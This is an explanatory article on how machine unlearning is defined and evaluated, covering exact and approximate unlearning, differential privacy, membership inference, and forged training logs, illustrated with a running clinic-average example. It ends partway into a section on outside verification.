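# How machine unlearning is defined and evaluated across training regimes and threat models

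## What machine unlearning is and the terms it uses

Machine unlearning is the attempt to leave a trained machine-learning model as it would be if it had never learned certain data, facts or abilities, without retraining it from scratch. *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (Cao and Yang, 2015) introduced the term for reversing the effect of a piece of training data on a model, and tested the idea on recommendation engines, spam filters and malware detectors. Researchers now also use the term for removing a novelist's books from a chatbot, or weapons knowledge from a model trained on much of the internet.

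A model as simple as an average can show most of the difficulties of unlearning. Suppose a clinic measures the blood pressure of ten patients and publishes the average, 130. One patient, Dana, whose reading was 166, later withdraws and asks the clinic to stop using that reading.

### Why deleting the record is not enough

The clinic can quickly delete Dana's row from its spreadsheet, but the published average remains 130. The other nine patients average 126, so Dana's reading still raises the published average by four points.

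Cao and Yang call everything computed from a record, directly or indirectly, the record's lineage. A member of their lab once lent a laptop to a friend, who searched for the quiz show "Jeopardy!". News about the show kept appearing on the lab member's phone even after he deleted the search from his history, presumably because the inference about his tastes had not been deleted with it. Data is easier to remove from structured storage than from a neural network, which has no separate entry for each person. Liu (2024) points out in *Machine Unlearning in 2024* that Google could honor European removal requests by taking links out of its index.

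Real withdrawals look much like Dana's. In *Making AI Forget You*, Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019) reproduce an email that one of them received from UK Biobank, which holds genetic and medical records from half a million volunteers. Some participants had withdrawn, and UK Biobank told researchers to stop using those participants' data. By then, scientists had trained thousands of classifiers on the records.

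The clinic can easily correct an average if it kept the total and the head count. It subtracts 166 from 1,300 to get 1,134, then divides by the new head count of 9 to get 126. Cao and Yang used the same kind of subtraction for unlearning. They rewrote learning algorithms so that the model depended on the training data only through a small number of stored sums. To forget an example, they subtracted its share from each sum. For one malware detector, this took just under a second, while retraining took more than a day.

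Unlearning is harder for algorithms that learn in steps. A neural network learns by making many small adjustments to its weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), and each adjustment builds on the previous ones. Removing one early example may change every later step, so there is no single term to subtract. Cao and Yang removed the example's contribution and let the algorithm run until it settled again, which works when it settles on a result that retraining could have produced. Retraining from scratch is the fallback, but *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, judges exact removal computationally infeasible for large language models. That judgment applies to retraining for each request. Liu notes that many companies retrain their models periodically anyway and could save up requests for the next round.

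### Why people ask for it

Privacy drove most of the early work on unlearning, under pressure from the European Union's "right to be forgotten". Copyright became a second motive once developers trained models on books and articles without their owners' agreement. Faulty data is as old a motive as privacy. A sensor can break, someone can mislabel a batch, or an attacker can plant doctored examples, which is known as poisoning. Cao and Yang describe how planted words led a spam detector to flag 60% of legitimate emails. The newest motive is to remove dangerous knowledge. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) cites attempts to remove what could help someone develop biological, chemical or cyber weapons.

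Liu sorts these motives into access revocation (private and copyrighted data) and model correction (anything that makes the model worse or more dangerous). The two have different standards for success. If Dana withdraws consent, the clinic must remove her reading even though it was accurate and the average is worse without it, and Dana may reasonably want proof. If the clinic discovers that Dana's blood-pressure cuff was broken, it only wants a more accurate average. Liu thinks correction can be useful in practice without formal guarantees, much as people already deploy models they consider safe enough.

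### The basic terms

The *forget set* is the training examples covered by a removal request. In the clinic example, it contains only Dana's reading. The *retain set* is the rest of the training data. The *retrained model* is the result of running the same training procedure from scratch on the retain set, which for the clinic is the average of 126. In symbols, if D is the training data, S the forget set and A the training procedure, the original model is A(D) and the retrained model is A(D∖S).

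The *reference* is what an unlearned model has to match, usually the retrained model. *Data deletion* removes the influence of named examples, while *knowledge removal* makes a model lack a fact or an ability, whichever examples taught it, and so needs a different reference. Researchers disagree about which of the two should be called "unlearning". If the request is that nobody should be able to learn from the clinic that its patients have high blood pressure, removing Dana's reading leaves 126, which still reveals that fact, as would the result of removing any other single patient's reading. Data deletion and knowledge removal both differ from *suppression*, which leaves the information in the model and changes only what is displayed, as if the clinic's website answered "not available" while 130 stayed in its file.

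*Utility* is how well the model still does what it is meant to keep doing. Any account of unlearning must include it because forgetting alone is easy. For example, a clinic could remove every trace of Dana's data from its average by replacing the average with zero, but this would also remove everyone else's data.

Under these definitions, a successfully unlearned model may still do well on the forget set. If the patient who withdrew had a reading of 127 instead, the other nine would average about 130.3, still a decent guess at the missing reading. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that a retrained neural network often classifies the forgotten examples correctly because it has learned the general pattern from similar ones. Data deletion should remove only the extra knowledge that came from training on those examples.

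### One dataset, many models

So far the clinic's procedure has had one possible result, but modern training usually involves randomness. Developers start a neural network from random weights and feed it the data in random order, so two runs on identical data give two slightly different models.

The clinic can imitate this by averaging five readings drawn at random from the ten. Each run now gives a different figure, and half of the possible draws leave Dana out. "The average without Dana" now refers to a range of possible numbers, some more likely than others. In the same way, "the retrained model" refers to a probability distribution over models. Cao and Yang had already noticed this problem and accepted an unlearned system if it agreed with any one of the possible retrained systems. Ginart and colleagues were stricter and required the deletion procedure to produce each possible model as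 often as retraining would. Their definition compares the distributions of models the two procedures produce, and a single finished model is only one draw from such a distribution.

### Training regimes

A *training regime* is how a model was trained, including whether it was trained in one run or in stages, by one party or many, and with or without preparation for deletion. The clinic's single average is a one-run regime. Suppose the clinic then invites everyone above that average back for a second test. Dana's reading raises the cutoff from 126 to 130, so a patient at 128 is not invited but would have been if Dana had not taken part. Deleting Dana's results from both rounds does not produce the second-round data that the clinic would have collected without her. Large language models are also typically trained in stages, first pretrained on a huge general collection and then fine-tuned on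 smaller, chosen ones. Liu considers fine-tuning data much easier to unlearn. When many parties train a model, the obstacle is access to the data. In federated learning, participants train a model jointly by sending updates to a server that combines them, much as several clinics might each send an average and a head count to a coordinator. The coordinator never held Dana's reading, so it cannot subtract it without help.

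### Threat models

A *threat model* states who might try to recover the removed information, what they can see and what they can do. The *observer* is the person or program against whom a guarantee is meant to hold. NIST (2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies attackers on machine-learning systems by their goals, capabilities and knowledge, all of which affect whether Dana's withdrawal protects Dana's reading. Someone who sees only the new average of 126 learns nothing about that reading. Someone who saved the old page can subtract nine times 126 from ten times 130 and get the exact reading, 166. The withdrawal exposed the reading even though the clinic did exactly what retraining would have done. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a differencing attack and notes that definitions satisfied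 by perfect retraining do not prevent it. Ginart and colleagues had earlier pointed out that deletion does not guarantee privacy, since a procedure that publishes its whole dataset can still support deletion. For dangerous knowledge, the observer of concern may instead be someone who has downloaded the weights and can train the model further.

### Membership inference

*Membership inference* is a test used to guess whether a given example was in a model's training data. The idea also works on averages, where geneticists used it first. In *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008) asked whether a known person's DNA was part of a pool when they could measure only the pool's average genetic make-up. At each position in the genome, they checked whether the person was closer to the pool or to a reference population.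 In Dana's case, suppose the general population averages 126. Dana's 166 is 40 away from that average and 36 away from the clinic's 130, so Dana is closer to the clinic's average by four points. On one measurement, that could easily be luck. Homer and colleagues added up these differences over about half a million positions and could detect people who had supplied less than 0.1% of the DNA.

After this finding came out, the US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, restricted access to such averages, according to *The Limits of Individual Identification from Sample Allele Frequencies*. However, the attack requires the target's own genome, which is hard to obtain. *Haplotype-based membership inference from summary genomic data* reports that the Institutes relaxed the rule for most studies in 2019.

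To judge whether an example was in a model's training data, an attacker usually measures the model's error on it. A low error suggests that it was, but the example might just be easy, so stronger attacks train comparison models, some with the example and some without, and check which group the target model resembles more closely. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) credits Shokri and colleagues with introducing the method. These attacks can test unlearning because, after a deletion, the forget set should look like data the model never saw. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 language models of up to a billion parameters to measure how well such attacks work. They scored each attack by the chance that it rates a random training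 example as more likely to be a member than a random unseen one, so random guessing scores 0.5. Under typical training conditions, the best attack stayed below 0.7. If an attack struggles to detect examples that are in the training data, its failure to detect deleted ones is weak evidence that they are gone.

### Differential privacy

*Differential privacy* limits how much one record can change the distribution of a procedure's outputs. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2017), the journal version of the 2006 paper that introduced differential privacy, defines this limit for any two datasets that differ by one person's record and any set of possible outputs. The probability that the output falls in that set with one dataset may be at most e^ε times the probability with the other. Choosing ε is a policy decision. An ε of 0.1 lets the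 probabilities differ by about 10%, and an ε of 1 lets them differ by a factor of about 2.7.

The standard way to achieve this is to add random noise in proportion to the most that one record could change the result. If all readings lie between 80 and 200, taking out or replacing one of ten patients moves the average by at most 12, so for ε = 1 the clinic adds noise with a typical size of 12. Its published figure then scatters around 130 with Dana and around 126 without her, and no figure is more than about 1.4 times as likely in one case as in the other. An onlooker can therefore conclude very little about Dana, but also little about the clinic's true average, since an error of 12 points is large for blood pressure. With ten thousand patients, one record could move the average by only 0.012, so the noise needed would be negligible.

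Differential privacy limits the influence of each record but does not hide general facts. In Dwork and colleagues' example, a study linking smoking to lung disease lets anyone infer that Alice, a known smoker, is at risk, whether or not she took part. Differential privacy also protects everyone in the data in advance, whereas unlearning starts with a request about particular data. Liu reports the observation that if a model comes out nearly the same with or without a given example, there is almost nothing to unlearn. For that reason, many definitions of unlearning apply differential privacy's e^ε comparison to unlearned and retrained models.

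### What a definition has to settle

Dana's request sounded simple, and the clinic still cannot say whether it has complied until someone answers four questions.

1. What is removed: Dana's reading, or something the clinic's patients taught it together?
2. What should the result match: the average of the other nine, the whole spread of averages that a random procedure could have produced, or a world in which nobody knew the fact?
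3. Who is looking, and did they save the old page?
4. How close is close enough?

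## Definitions that compare the result with a retrained model

Most formal definitions of data deletion compare the unlearned model with a retrained model. They differ in how closely the two must match and in whether they add noise to the retrained model before the comparison. The choice about noise determines whether a useless unlearning algorithm can satisfy the definition.

### Exact unlearning

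Let U be the unlearning algorithm. It receives the trained model A(D), the forget set S and some stored information T(D), which can be anything from a head count to the entire training set. U performs *exact unlearning* for the training procedure A if, for every dataset D, every forget set S and every set R of possible models,

Pr[U(A(D), S, T(D)) ∈ R] = Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ R].

Pr is the probability over the random choices in training and unlearning. R stands for any test an observer might run on the model, such as "is the average above 128?" or "does the network recognize this face?". Under the equation, the unlearned model passes every such test with exactly the same probability as a retrained model. The equation compares two procedures, and whether the equality can be established from a single finished model is a separate question.

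Ginart and colleagues stated this condition for deleting one example chosen without looking at the trained model. Retraining always satisfies it. The clinic's subtraction also satisfies it, because it turns 130 into 126, the same result as retraining.

Randomness in training makes the condition harder to meet. The clinic from the earlier example averages five readings drawn at random from ten. When Dana withdraws, it could leave the average alone if the draw missed Dana's reading, and otherwise average the other four. This fails the condition because retraining would average five of the nine remaining readings, and averages of four have a different spread. The clinic could fix the problem by drawing a fifth reading to replace Dana's, but only if it had kept the unused readings. Lu, Sekhari and Sridharan (2025), in *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms*, use a procedure like the first one to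 argue that the standard definition is too strict. They point out that someone who sees only the new average and the four stored readings learns nothing about the deleted one, so it is odd to reject the method.

### Allowing a small difference

Exact unlearning usually takes too much computation for models that learn in steps, so researchers allow a small mismatch with the retrained model. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) shows why it is not enough to require that the unlearned weights be close to the retrained ones. For example, a linear model might start with all its weights at zero and train on examples that each have a feature no other example shares. The weight on the seventh example's unique feature moves away from zero only if that example was in the training data. An unlearner could shrink that weight to a millionth and produce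 a model very close to the retrained one, but anyone who reads the weight could still tell that the example was there.

The usual remedy is to blur the weights with random noise and compare probabilities. An algorithm U is *(ε, δ)-unlearning* for A if, for every D, S and R, both of these hold:

Pr[U(A(D), S, T(D)) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ R] + δ

Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(A(D), S, T(D)) ∈ R] + δ

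As in differential privacy, ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities. An ε of 0.5 lets one be about 1.65 times the other. δ is an extra allowance, which Guo and colleagues describe as a bound on the probability that the ratio limit fails. It has to be tiny, because with δ = 0.01 an unlearner could retrain properly 99 times in 100, do nothing the other time, and still pass. With ε = δ = 0, the two inequalities together give exact unlearning.

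The first inequality prevents the unlearner from often producing models that retraining would hardly ever produce. The second covers the reverse case. Suppose retraining gives an average of 125, 126 or 127 with equal probability, and the unlearner always gives 126. The unlearner produces 126 three times as often as retraining does, so it satisfies the first inequality with e^ε = 3 and δ = 0. But an observer who sees 125 can be certain that the model came from retraining. To satisfy the second inequality, δ would have to be at least 2/3, because retraining gives 125 or 127 two times in three and the unlearner never does. An appendix by Ginart and colleagues relaxes their exact definition in the first direction only, and they acknowledge this gap. (They also use the letter δ for something else, a multiplier that plays the role of e^−ε.)

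### What to compare with

Much of the later work builds on the following versions of the definition. Guo and colleagues apply the two inequalities above to the removal of one example. *Descent-to-Delete* (Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi, 2020) covers a running sequence of additions and deletions and requires the match to hold after every step. *Remember What You Want to Forget* (Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues, 2021) covers a batch of up to m deletions and gives the unlearner only the forget set and some stored statistics, not the training set.

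| Version | Request | What the unlearner receives | What its output must match | How closely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ginart and colleagues | One example | Model, stored metadata, training set | Retrained model | Same distribution |
| Guo and colleagues | One example | Model, training set | Retrained model | Within ε, or within ε and δ |
| Neel and colleagues | A sequence of additions and deletions | Previous model, current data | Retrained model after the same publishing step | Within ε and δ at each step |
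| Sekhari and colleagues | Up to m examples at once | Model, forget set, stored statistics | The unlearner's own output on the retrained model, with nothing to delete | Within ε and δ |

The last row contains the main difference. Sekhari and colleagues replace A(D∖S) in both inequalities with

U(A(D∖S), ∅, T(D∖S)),

where ∅ is an empty request. In words, they retrain without the forget set, run the unlearning algorithm on the result with nobody to delete, and compare that with the unlearned model.

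They do this to keep noise out of training. If training is deterministic, retraining has only one possible result. An unlearner with even a tiny error will almost never produce exactly that result, so it fails the inequalities. Under the first kind of comparison, the developer therefore has to randomize training, which makes the model worse even if nobody asks for a deletion. Under the second kind, the developer can train without noise and let the unlearner add it, since the same noise then appears on both sides. Basaran, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data*, adopt the definition of Sekhari and colleagues for a similar reason.

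For the clinic, this means publishing an exact 130 until someone withdraws and a noisy figure afterward. The guarantee is that the noisy figure looks like a noisy version of 126. But a clinic that had never recruited Dana would have published exactly 126, so anyone who can recognize the noise learns that someone withdrew. The first kind of comparison would not allow this.

Neel and colleagues' definition falls between the two. They pass the updated and retrained models through a publishing function, which typically adds noise, and compare only the outputs. The clinic could keep an exact average in a private file, update it after each withdrawal and publish a noisy copy. They call such a file "secret state" and call unlearning "perfect" only if it works from the published copy alone, though it can still be approximate.

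Later papers often do not keep these definitions separate. Lu and colleagues cite both Sekhari and colleagues and Guo and colleagues for the version with an empty request, but Guo and colleagues do not use that version. Triantafillou and colleagues credit Neel and colleagues with a definition that leaves out the publishing function. A reader who sees "(ε, δ)-unlearning" in a paper has to check which comparison the term refers to.

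Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, give a form that covers both kinds. They require only that some *certifying algorithm* exist, which sees the retain set and never the forget set, and whose output is within ε and δ of the unlearned model for every D and S. If the certifying algorithm is ordinary training, this gives the definitions of Ginart and colleagues and Guo and colleagues. If it is training followed by an empty unlearning request, it gives the version of Sekhari and colleagues, which is the one Koloskova and colleagues mostly use. The certifying algorithm is there for the proof, and nobody has to run it. (They write the condition for single outputs. With continuous noise, every exact output has probability zero, so the condition has to apply to sets of outputs, as in the other versions.)

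This form shows that, under each definition, an unlearned model is acceptable if a procedure that never used the forget set could have produced it about as often as the unlearning method does. That procedure need not be a sensible way to train a model.

### An unlearner that always gives the same answer

If the clinic responds to every withdrawal by publishing 0, the unlearner always gives 0 and retraining, which gives an average of 126, never does. Compared with retraining, the unlearner could therefore pass only with δ = 1. The result changes if the comparison is instead with the same unlearner run on 126 with an empty deletion request. That also gives 0, so the unlearner passes with ε = δ = 0.

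It also satisfies Koloskova and colleagues' general definition if the certifying algorithm always returns 0. It can even satisfy Neel and colleagues' version if the publishing function always publishes 0.

A less trivial unlearner could use the same loophole by discarding the trained model and training a new one on a random tenth of the retain set. Given the same retain set and an empty deletion request, it would do exactly the same thing, so it passes the second kind of comparison perfectly. This takes much less compute than full retraining, but the new model may be much worse.

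The deletion guarantee still holds, because a published 0 reveals nothing about Dana's reading. Differential privacy also allows a procedure that ignores its data. But the guarantee needs a separate requirement on utility. Sekhari and colleagues require good performance on new data. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (Zou, Auddy and colleagues, 2025) instead measures how much the unlearned model's prediction error on a new example differs from the retrained model's.

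The first kind of comparison partly includes a utility requirement. If R is the set of models that make a mistake on some new example, the first inequality limits how often the unlearned model makes that mistake. Averaged over examples, its error rate is at most e^ε times the retrained model's, plus δ. With ε = 0.5 and a tiny δ, if the retrained model's error rate is 5%, the unlearned model's is at most about 8.2%. This bound is useful only if the retrained model is good, because a developer could still satisfy the definition with a training procedure that produces useless models.

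### A worked average

If one person withdraws from a published average of 1,000 values between 0 and 1, and the unlearner leaves the average unchanged, it differs from the average recomputed without that person's value by at most 1/1,000. The difference is this large when the deleted value is at one end of the range and all the others are at the opposite end.

To hide this error, the unlearner can add noise drawn from a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution). Sekhari and colleagues and Basaran and colleagues both use the standard formula for its standard deviation,

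σ = (Δ/ε) · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)),

where Δ is the largest possible distance between the unlearner's result before noise and the retrained result. For ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, the square root is about 4.84. Dividing by 0.5 and multiplying by 0.001 gives noise of about 0.0097. The comparison here is with an empty request, so the retrained average gets the same noise.

This much noise is tolerable. If the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an average of 1,000 of them already has a sampling error of about 0.0091, which is about the size of the noise.

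If the unlearner has to cover 50 deletions, leaving the average unchanged could give an error of 50/1,000, or 0.05. To keep the guarantee as strong as before, the noise must also grow fiftyfold, to about 0.48. That makes the published average useless, because if the true average is 0.5, roughly three in ten published figures would fall below 0 or above 1.

This noise only covers an error that the unlearner could have avoided. If it has the sum and the count, it can subtract the 50 deleted values from the sum and divide by 950. This gives exactly the retrained average, so Δ = 0 and it needs no noise. Sekhari and colleagues use this method as their example of unlearning with ε = δ = 0.

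Subtraction works only if the information it requires is kept after training. If Dana's clinic knows its average of 130 and Dana's reading of 166, but not how many patients it averaged, it cannot tell whether the average without Dana is 126 (if there were ten patients) or 129.6 (if there were a hundred). Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) prove more generally in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* that information discarded in training may be needed later for deletion.

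### Deletion by differentially private training

The clinic could also add the noise during training and then ignore the withdrawal. When S contains a single example, D and D∖S differ by one record, so a differentially private training algorithm A already keeps the original model A(D) close enough to the retrained model A(D∖S). As Guo and colleagues note, the unlearner can then satisfy the definition by returning the model unchanged.

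A model can support unlearning without being differentially private. A nearest-neighbor classifier labels a new case by looking up the most similar stored examples. Deleting an example's row gives exactly the same classifier as retraining without that example. But the classifier stores everyone's data, so it is not differentially private.

The guarantee weakens quickly with many deletions because each one can multiply the probabilities by another factor of e^ε. With ε = 0.5, a single deletion allows a factor of 1.65, ten allow about 148 and fifty allow about 72 billion, which makes the bound almost meaningless. The allowance δ grows as well. A developer can keep the total at 0.5 by training with enough noise for a group of fifty, which is why the worked average had noise of 0.48. Ginart and colleagues point out that the developer must then choose the group size at training time, before knowing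 how many people will withdraw. They add that differential privacy does not hide the number of records, so a model that ignores deletions could reveal how many there have been.

Errors can also build up over repeated deletions in methods that correct the model each time. Guo and colleagues found that the worst-case error of their correction, before noise, grows in proportion to the number of removals, so noise that was sufficient for the first removal may be too little by the hundredth.

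### Deletion capacity

Sekhari and colleagues combine deletion and utility in one number, the *deletion capacity* of a training procedure and its unlearner. This is the largest number of examples that can be deleted while the pair remains (ε, δ)-unlearning and its expected loss on new data stays within 0.01 of the lowest achievable loss. The loss must stay within that margin even if the worst possible group of that size withdraws. An unlearner that always returns 0 usually has no deletion capacity, because its loss is too high even before anyone withdraws.

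Even perfect unlearning can delete only a limited amount of data before the model's excess loss passes a set limit, here 0.01. For example, a model might predict new coin flips from the average of 1,000 past flips, half of them 1 and half 0, with squared error as the loss. The best prediction is 0.5. If all the people who withdraw have a 1, the average of the rest falls. After 166 withdrawals it is about 0.40 and the excess loss is just under 0.01, so one more withdrawal takes it over the limit. Retraining would give the same averages, so the excess loss comes from the remaining data. Sekhari and colleagues prove that for some learning problems no unlearner can delete more than a fixed fraction of the data without exceeding the limit, even if it can use the whole retain set.

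The method of unlearning matters more when a model has many parameters. Suppose there are n training examples, d parameters and m deletions. For an average, ignoring the deletions leaves an error of up to m/n, and noise of that size in each of d parameters adds up to about √d · m/n. Keeping this total small limits m to about n/√d, the capacity of differentially private training. Sekhari and colleagues' unlearner instead corrects the model using the forget set and stored information about the curvature of the loss. This leaves an error of only about (m/n)², which raises the capacity to about n/d^(1/4). With a million examples and 10,000 parameters, and ignoring constants, differentially private training could handle about 10,000 deletions and Sekhari and colleagues' unlearner about 100,000.

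Those results assume a convex (bowl-shaped) loss, which most neural networks do not have. The better method also has to store d² numbers, or 100 million in this example, however small the training set is.

Later work settled two questions that Sekhari and colleagues had left open. *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy* (Huang and Canonne, 2023) determined how much deletion capacity differentially private methods can achieve. *The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* (2024) proved that other methods can have a capacity that does not shrink with the number of parameters, at least when the forgotten examples resemble the rest of the data. Differentially private training is therefore a simple way to satisfy the definition, but it can support fewer deletions than other methods because it must cover every possible withdrawal in advance,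 without information about who will withdraw.

### Worst-case and typical-case guarantees

The inequalities have to hold for every possible dataset, however unlikely. This caused no problem in the worked average because every value lay between 0 and 1. If the values instead followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, they would have no upper limit. A single person could then in principle move the average by any amount, and no finite amount of noise would cover every case.

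The chance that at least one of 1,000 such values lies more than five standard deviations from the center is about 0.0006, so noise sized for an error of about 0.005 would cover more than 99.9% of the datasets that could arise. Zou and colleagues turn this reasoning into a definition that requires the ratio limit to hold for every dataset in a collection with a total probability of at least 1 − φ, and for every forget set up to a given size. Guo and colleagues' version without δ corresponds to φ = 0. Zou and colleagues argue that φ = 0 can be impossible to achieve when a model has about as many parameters as training examples, because the worst-case error may grow without limit. They also argue that accepting a very small φ can greatly reduce the noise needed.

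The number δ allows for unlucky random choices by the algorithm and applies to everyone in every dataset, while φ allows for unlucky datasets, which may have no guarantee at all. In the bell-curve example, these are the datasets that contain an extreme value. The person with that value influenced the average most and so has the most to gain from deletion, but a typical-case guarantee may not protect them.

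## Whether a finished model can show that data was deleted

The definitions of exact and (ε, δ)-unlearning compare procedures, but a person who asks for deletion usually sees only one finished model. Suppose the clinic publishes the average of five readings drawn at random from its ten, and it draws 110, 120, 124, 130 and Dana's 166. The average is 130. After Dana withdraws, the clinic leaves the figure unchanged but says it drew five readings again from the other nine patients and got 120, 124, 130, 136 and 140. Those also average 130, so the published figure cannot show whether the clinic is lying.

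### The argument about weights

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that neural networks have the same problem.

1. Many papers count a model as unlearned if its weights match, or nearly match, weights that training on the retain set could have produced.
2. Neural networks usually learn from small batches of examples, and each step depends only on the average update over the batch. Different batches can have nearly the same average.
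3. So if a model was trained with Dana's data, some sequence of batches without that data may lead to the same weights.
4. Such a model would count as unlearned before anyone had changed it.
5. Closeness of weights therefore cannot show that data was deleted. Unlearning has to be defined by the procedure, and an auditor has to check both that the procedure removes data and that the owner ran it.

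Researchers already had reasons to distrust closeness of weights as evidence of deletion. Guo and colleagues showed with a linear model that nearly identical weights can still reveal a deleted example. Models with similar weights can also behave very differently. In *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026) flipped the signs of some first-layer weights in five image classifiers. This moved the weights by at most 2% of their overall size, but accuracy fell by 12 to 82 percentage points.

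### Building a training record without the example

The third step of the argument needs the most support. Thudi and colleagues start from a training log, which contains saved copies of the weights (checkpoints), the batch used at each step and the training settings. A verifier loads a checkpoint, repeats the next step with the recorded batch and measures how far the result is from the next checkpoint. The verifier must allow a small mismatch because computers round numbers and may add them in a different order each time.

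Researchers first proposed these logs as proof that someone had trained a model rather than stolen it. A thief has only the final weights and would have to invent the whole log, but an owner who wants to fake a deletion already has a genuine log and only needs to change the steps that used the deleted example. Thudi and colleagues call this *forging*. For each of those steps, they drew many random batches from the remaining data and kept the one whose update landed closest to the next checkpoint. The forged log has the same checkpoints as the original and differs only in the data it lists.

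Forging is easier with large batches. If the updates from single examples have total variance σ², the average over b examples has variance σ²/b. The chance that this average lands further than τ from its mean is then at most σ²/(bτ²). With σ² = 1 and τ = 0.1, that limit is 10% for batches of 1,000 and 0.1% for batches of 100,000, so two very large batches from the same source almost always give similar updates. Thudi and colleagues use this to prove that forging is possible at any tolerance above zero if the owner can choose the batch size and keep collecting data. Almost any dataset can then be extended to one whose logs could be forged from entirely separate data. This does not prove that an owner can forge the log of a particular model whose training batches are already fixed.

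They also tried forging in practice, on a small network trained to read handwritten digits. With batches of 1,000 images, the error was about 10⁻⁶ per forged step. It stayed below 10⁻⁴ even when they chose replacements from only a sixtieth of the data.

The verifier starts each step from a saved checkpoint, so an error in one step does not affect the next. Actually training on the forged batches would involve no such resets, and small early differences can lead to a very different final model. A forged log with some error therefore shows that each step could have happened without the deleted example, but not that training without it would have produced this model.

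*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) uses the same construction to forge a log that also lets an owner deny that a given example was ever in the training data.

### Detecting a forged log

An error of 10⁻⁶ would reveal a forgery only if repeating the steps in an honest log gives a smaller error. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) measured this honest error for four kinds of network. For the digit-reading network, it was about 10⁻⁸ on the same type of graphics processor, a hundred times smaller than Thudi and colleagues' forging error. When Suliman and colleagues had to replace every example in a batch, their forging error was at least 10,000 times the largest honest error at standard precision. With bfloat16, a less precise number format, it was still about 100 times the largest honest error.

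Replacing one example was easier in a large batch, because the other examples determined most of the update. With bfloat16 and batches of 100, the forging error was sometimes no larger than the honest error. Forging also worked better when the model already had a low loss on the example, since the example then had little effect on the update. But a forger has to replace the example every time it appears, including early in training, when its effect is often large.

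Choosing the tolerance is difficult. A verifier who sets it at 10⁻⁸, based on honest errors seen on one processor, might reject an honest log from another. Suliman and colleagues measured errors of up to 10⁻⁶ between two types of processor. A tolerance of 10⁻⁶ would accept that log, but it might also accept some of the forgeries by Thudi and colleagues.

Baluta and colleagues would allow no error when a verifier recomputes a training step. In *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023), they give conditions under which a step provably cannot be forged, and every checkpoint they sampled met those conditions. Suliman and colleagues object that the proof covers only existing forging methods. They confirm that recomputation can produce zero error on the original hardware with the right settings, but a verifier may not have that hardware.

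Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, instead calculate how rare suitable replacements are. They prove that the volume of data points whose update matches the original's within a tolerance τ shrinks like τ^((d−r)/2). Here d is the number of features in an example, and r is roughly the number of directions in which changing the example hardly changes the update. With d = 10 and r = 2, a tolerance ten times stricter makes the volume 10,000 times smaller. A random data point is therefore very unlikely to work, but a forger can search for one that does. Dixit and colleagues expect such points to look unusual enough for statistical tests to detect. Their bound applies to single steps, so it does not measure how hard it is to forge a whole log.

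### Which definition the argument defeats

Thudi and colleagues' argument refutes definitions based only on one set of weights, such as a requirement that the weights be within some distance of a retrained model's. Exact and (ε, δ)-unlearning are unaffected because they are defined by the distribution of models an algorithm produces.

In the clinic example, ignoring withdrawals and redrawing without Dana's reading produce clearly different distributions of figures, even though either could have produced the published 130. Suppose the other nine readings are 110, 118, 120, 124, 128, 128, 130, 136 and 140. No five of them average more than 132.4, but with Dana's reading included, 86 of the 252 possible draws of five do. A clinic that ignores withdrawals would therefore publish a figure above 132.4 about a third of the time, while one that redraws from the nine never would. Ignoring withdrawals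 can satisfy (ε, δ)-unlearning only if δ is at least 0.34, which is far too large to be useful.

Thudi and colleagues anticipate part of this reply, arguing that an owner could match the whole distribution by changing how batches are drawn from the retain set. But the definition fixes the retraining procedure in advance, and the new sampling rule would generally have to depend on the deleted data. If Dana's reading had been 90 instead of 166, a clinic that ignored withdrawals would have published lower figures on average, even with the other nine readings unchanged. No rule that uses only those nine readings could closely match both distributions. This approach therefore also fails under Koloskova and colleagues' general definition, which allows any comparison procedure that does not use the forget set.

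Alkhatib and colleagues go further and say that forging also undermines exact and (ε, δ)-unlearning. But the definition they state depends on probabilities over the algorithms' random choices, so a forged log from one run cannot make a method that leaves the model unchanged satisfy it. Forging does show that a log may be poor evidence that the owner used a method that satisfies the definition. Thudi and colleagues make this narrower point when they say that methods with proven guarantees still need a separate check that the owner used them.

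Alkhatib and colleagues prefer to define unlearning by its outcome. Someone first decides which outputs are acceptable. The model's outputs must be acceptable with probability at least 1 − α on the kind of data it should keep, and unacceptable with probability at least β on the kind it should forget. An outsider with suitable test data can check this without a log or a retrained model.

This definition fits some requests better than others. Alkhatib and colleagues show that an image generator trained on openly licensed pictures could still draw SpongeBob, so retraining without certain pictures may not satisfy a copyright owner. But an output filter can make a model meet their definition without changing its weights. That would not satisfy Dana, who asked the clinic to stop using the reading. Alkhatib and colleagues acknowledge that data-protection law mainly governs how organizations process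 data, and suggest handling that requirement separately.

### What an outsider can check

An outsider may have access to a model's outputs, weights or training log. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of verification methods, assumes that a dishonest provider controls the whole training process and can alter logs or adjust the final model to pass a check.

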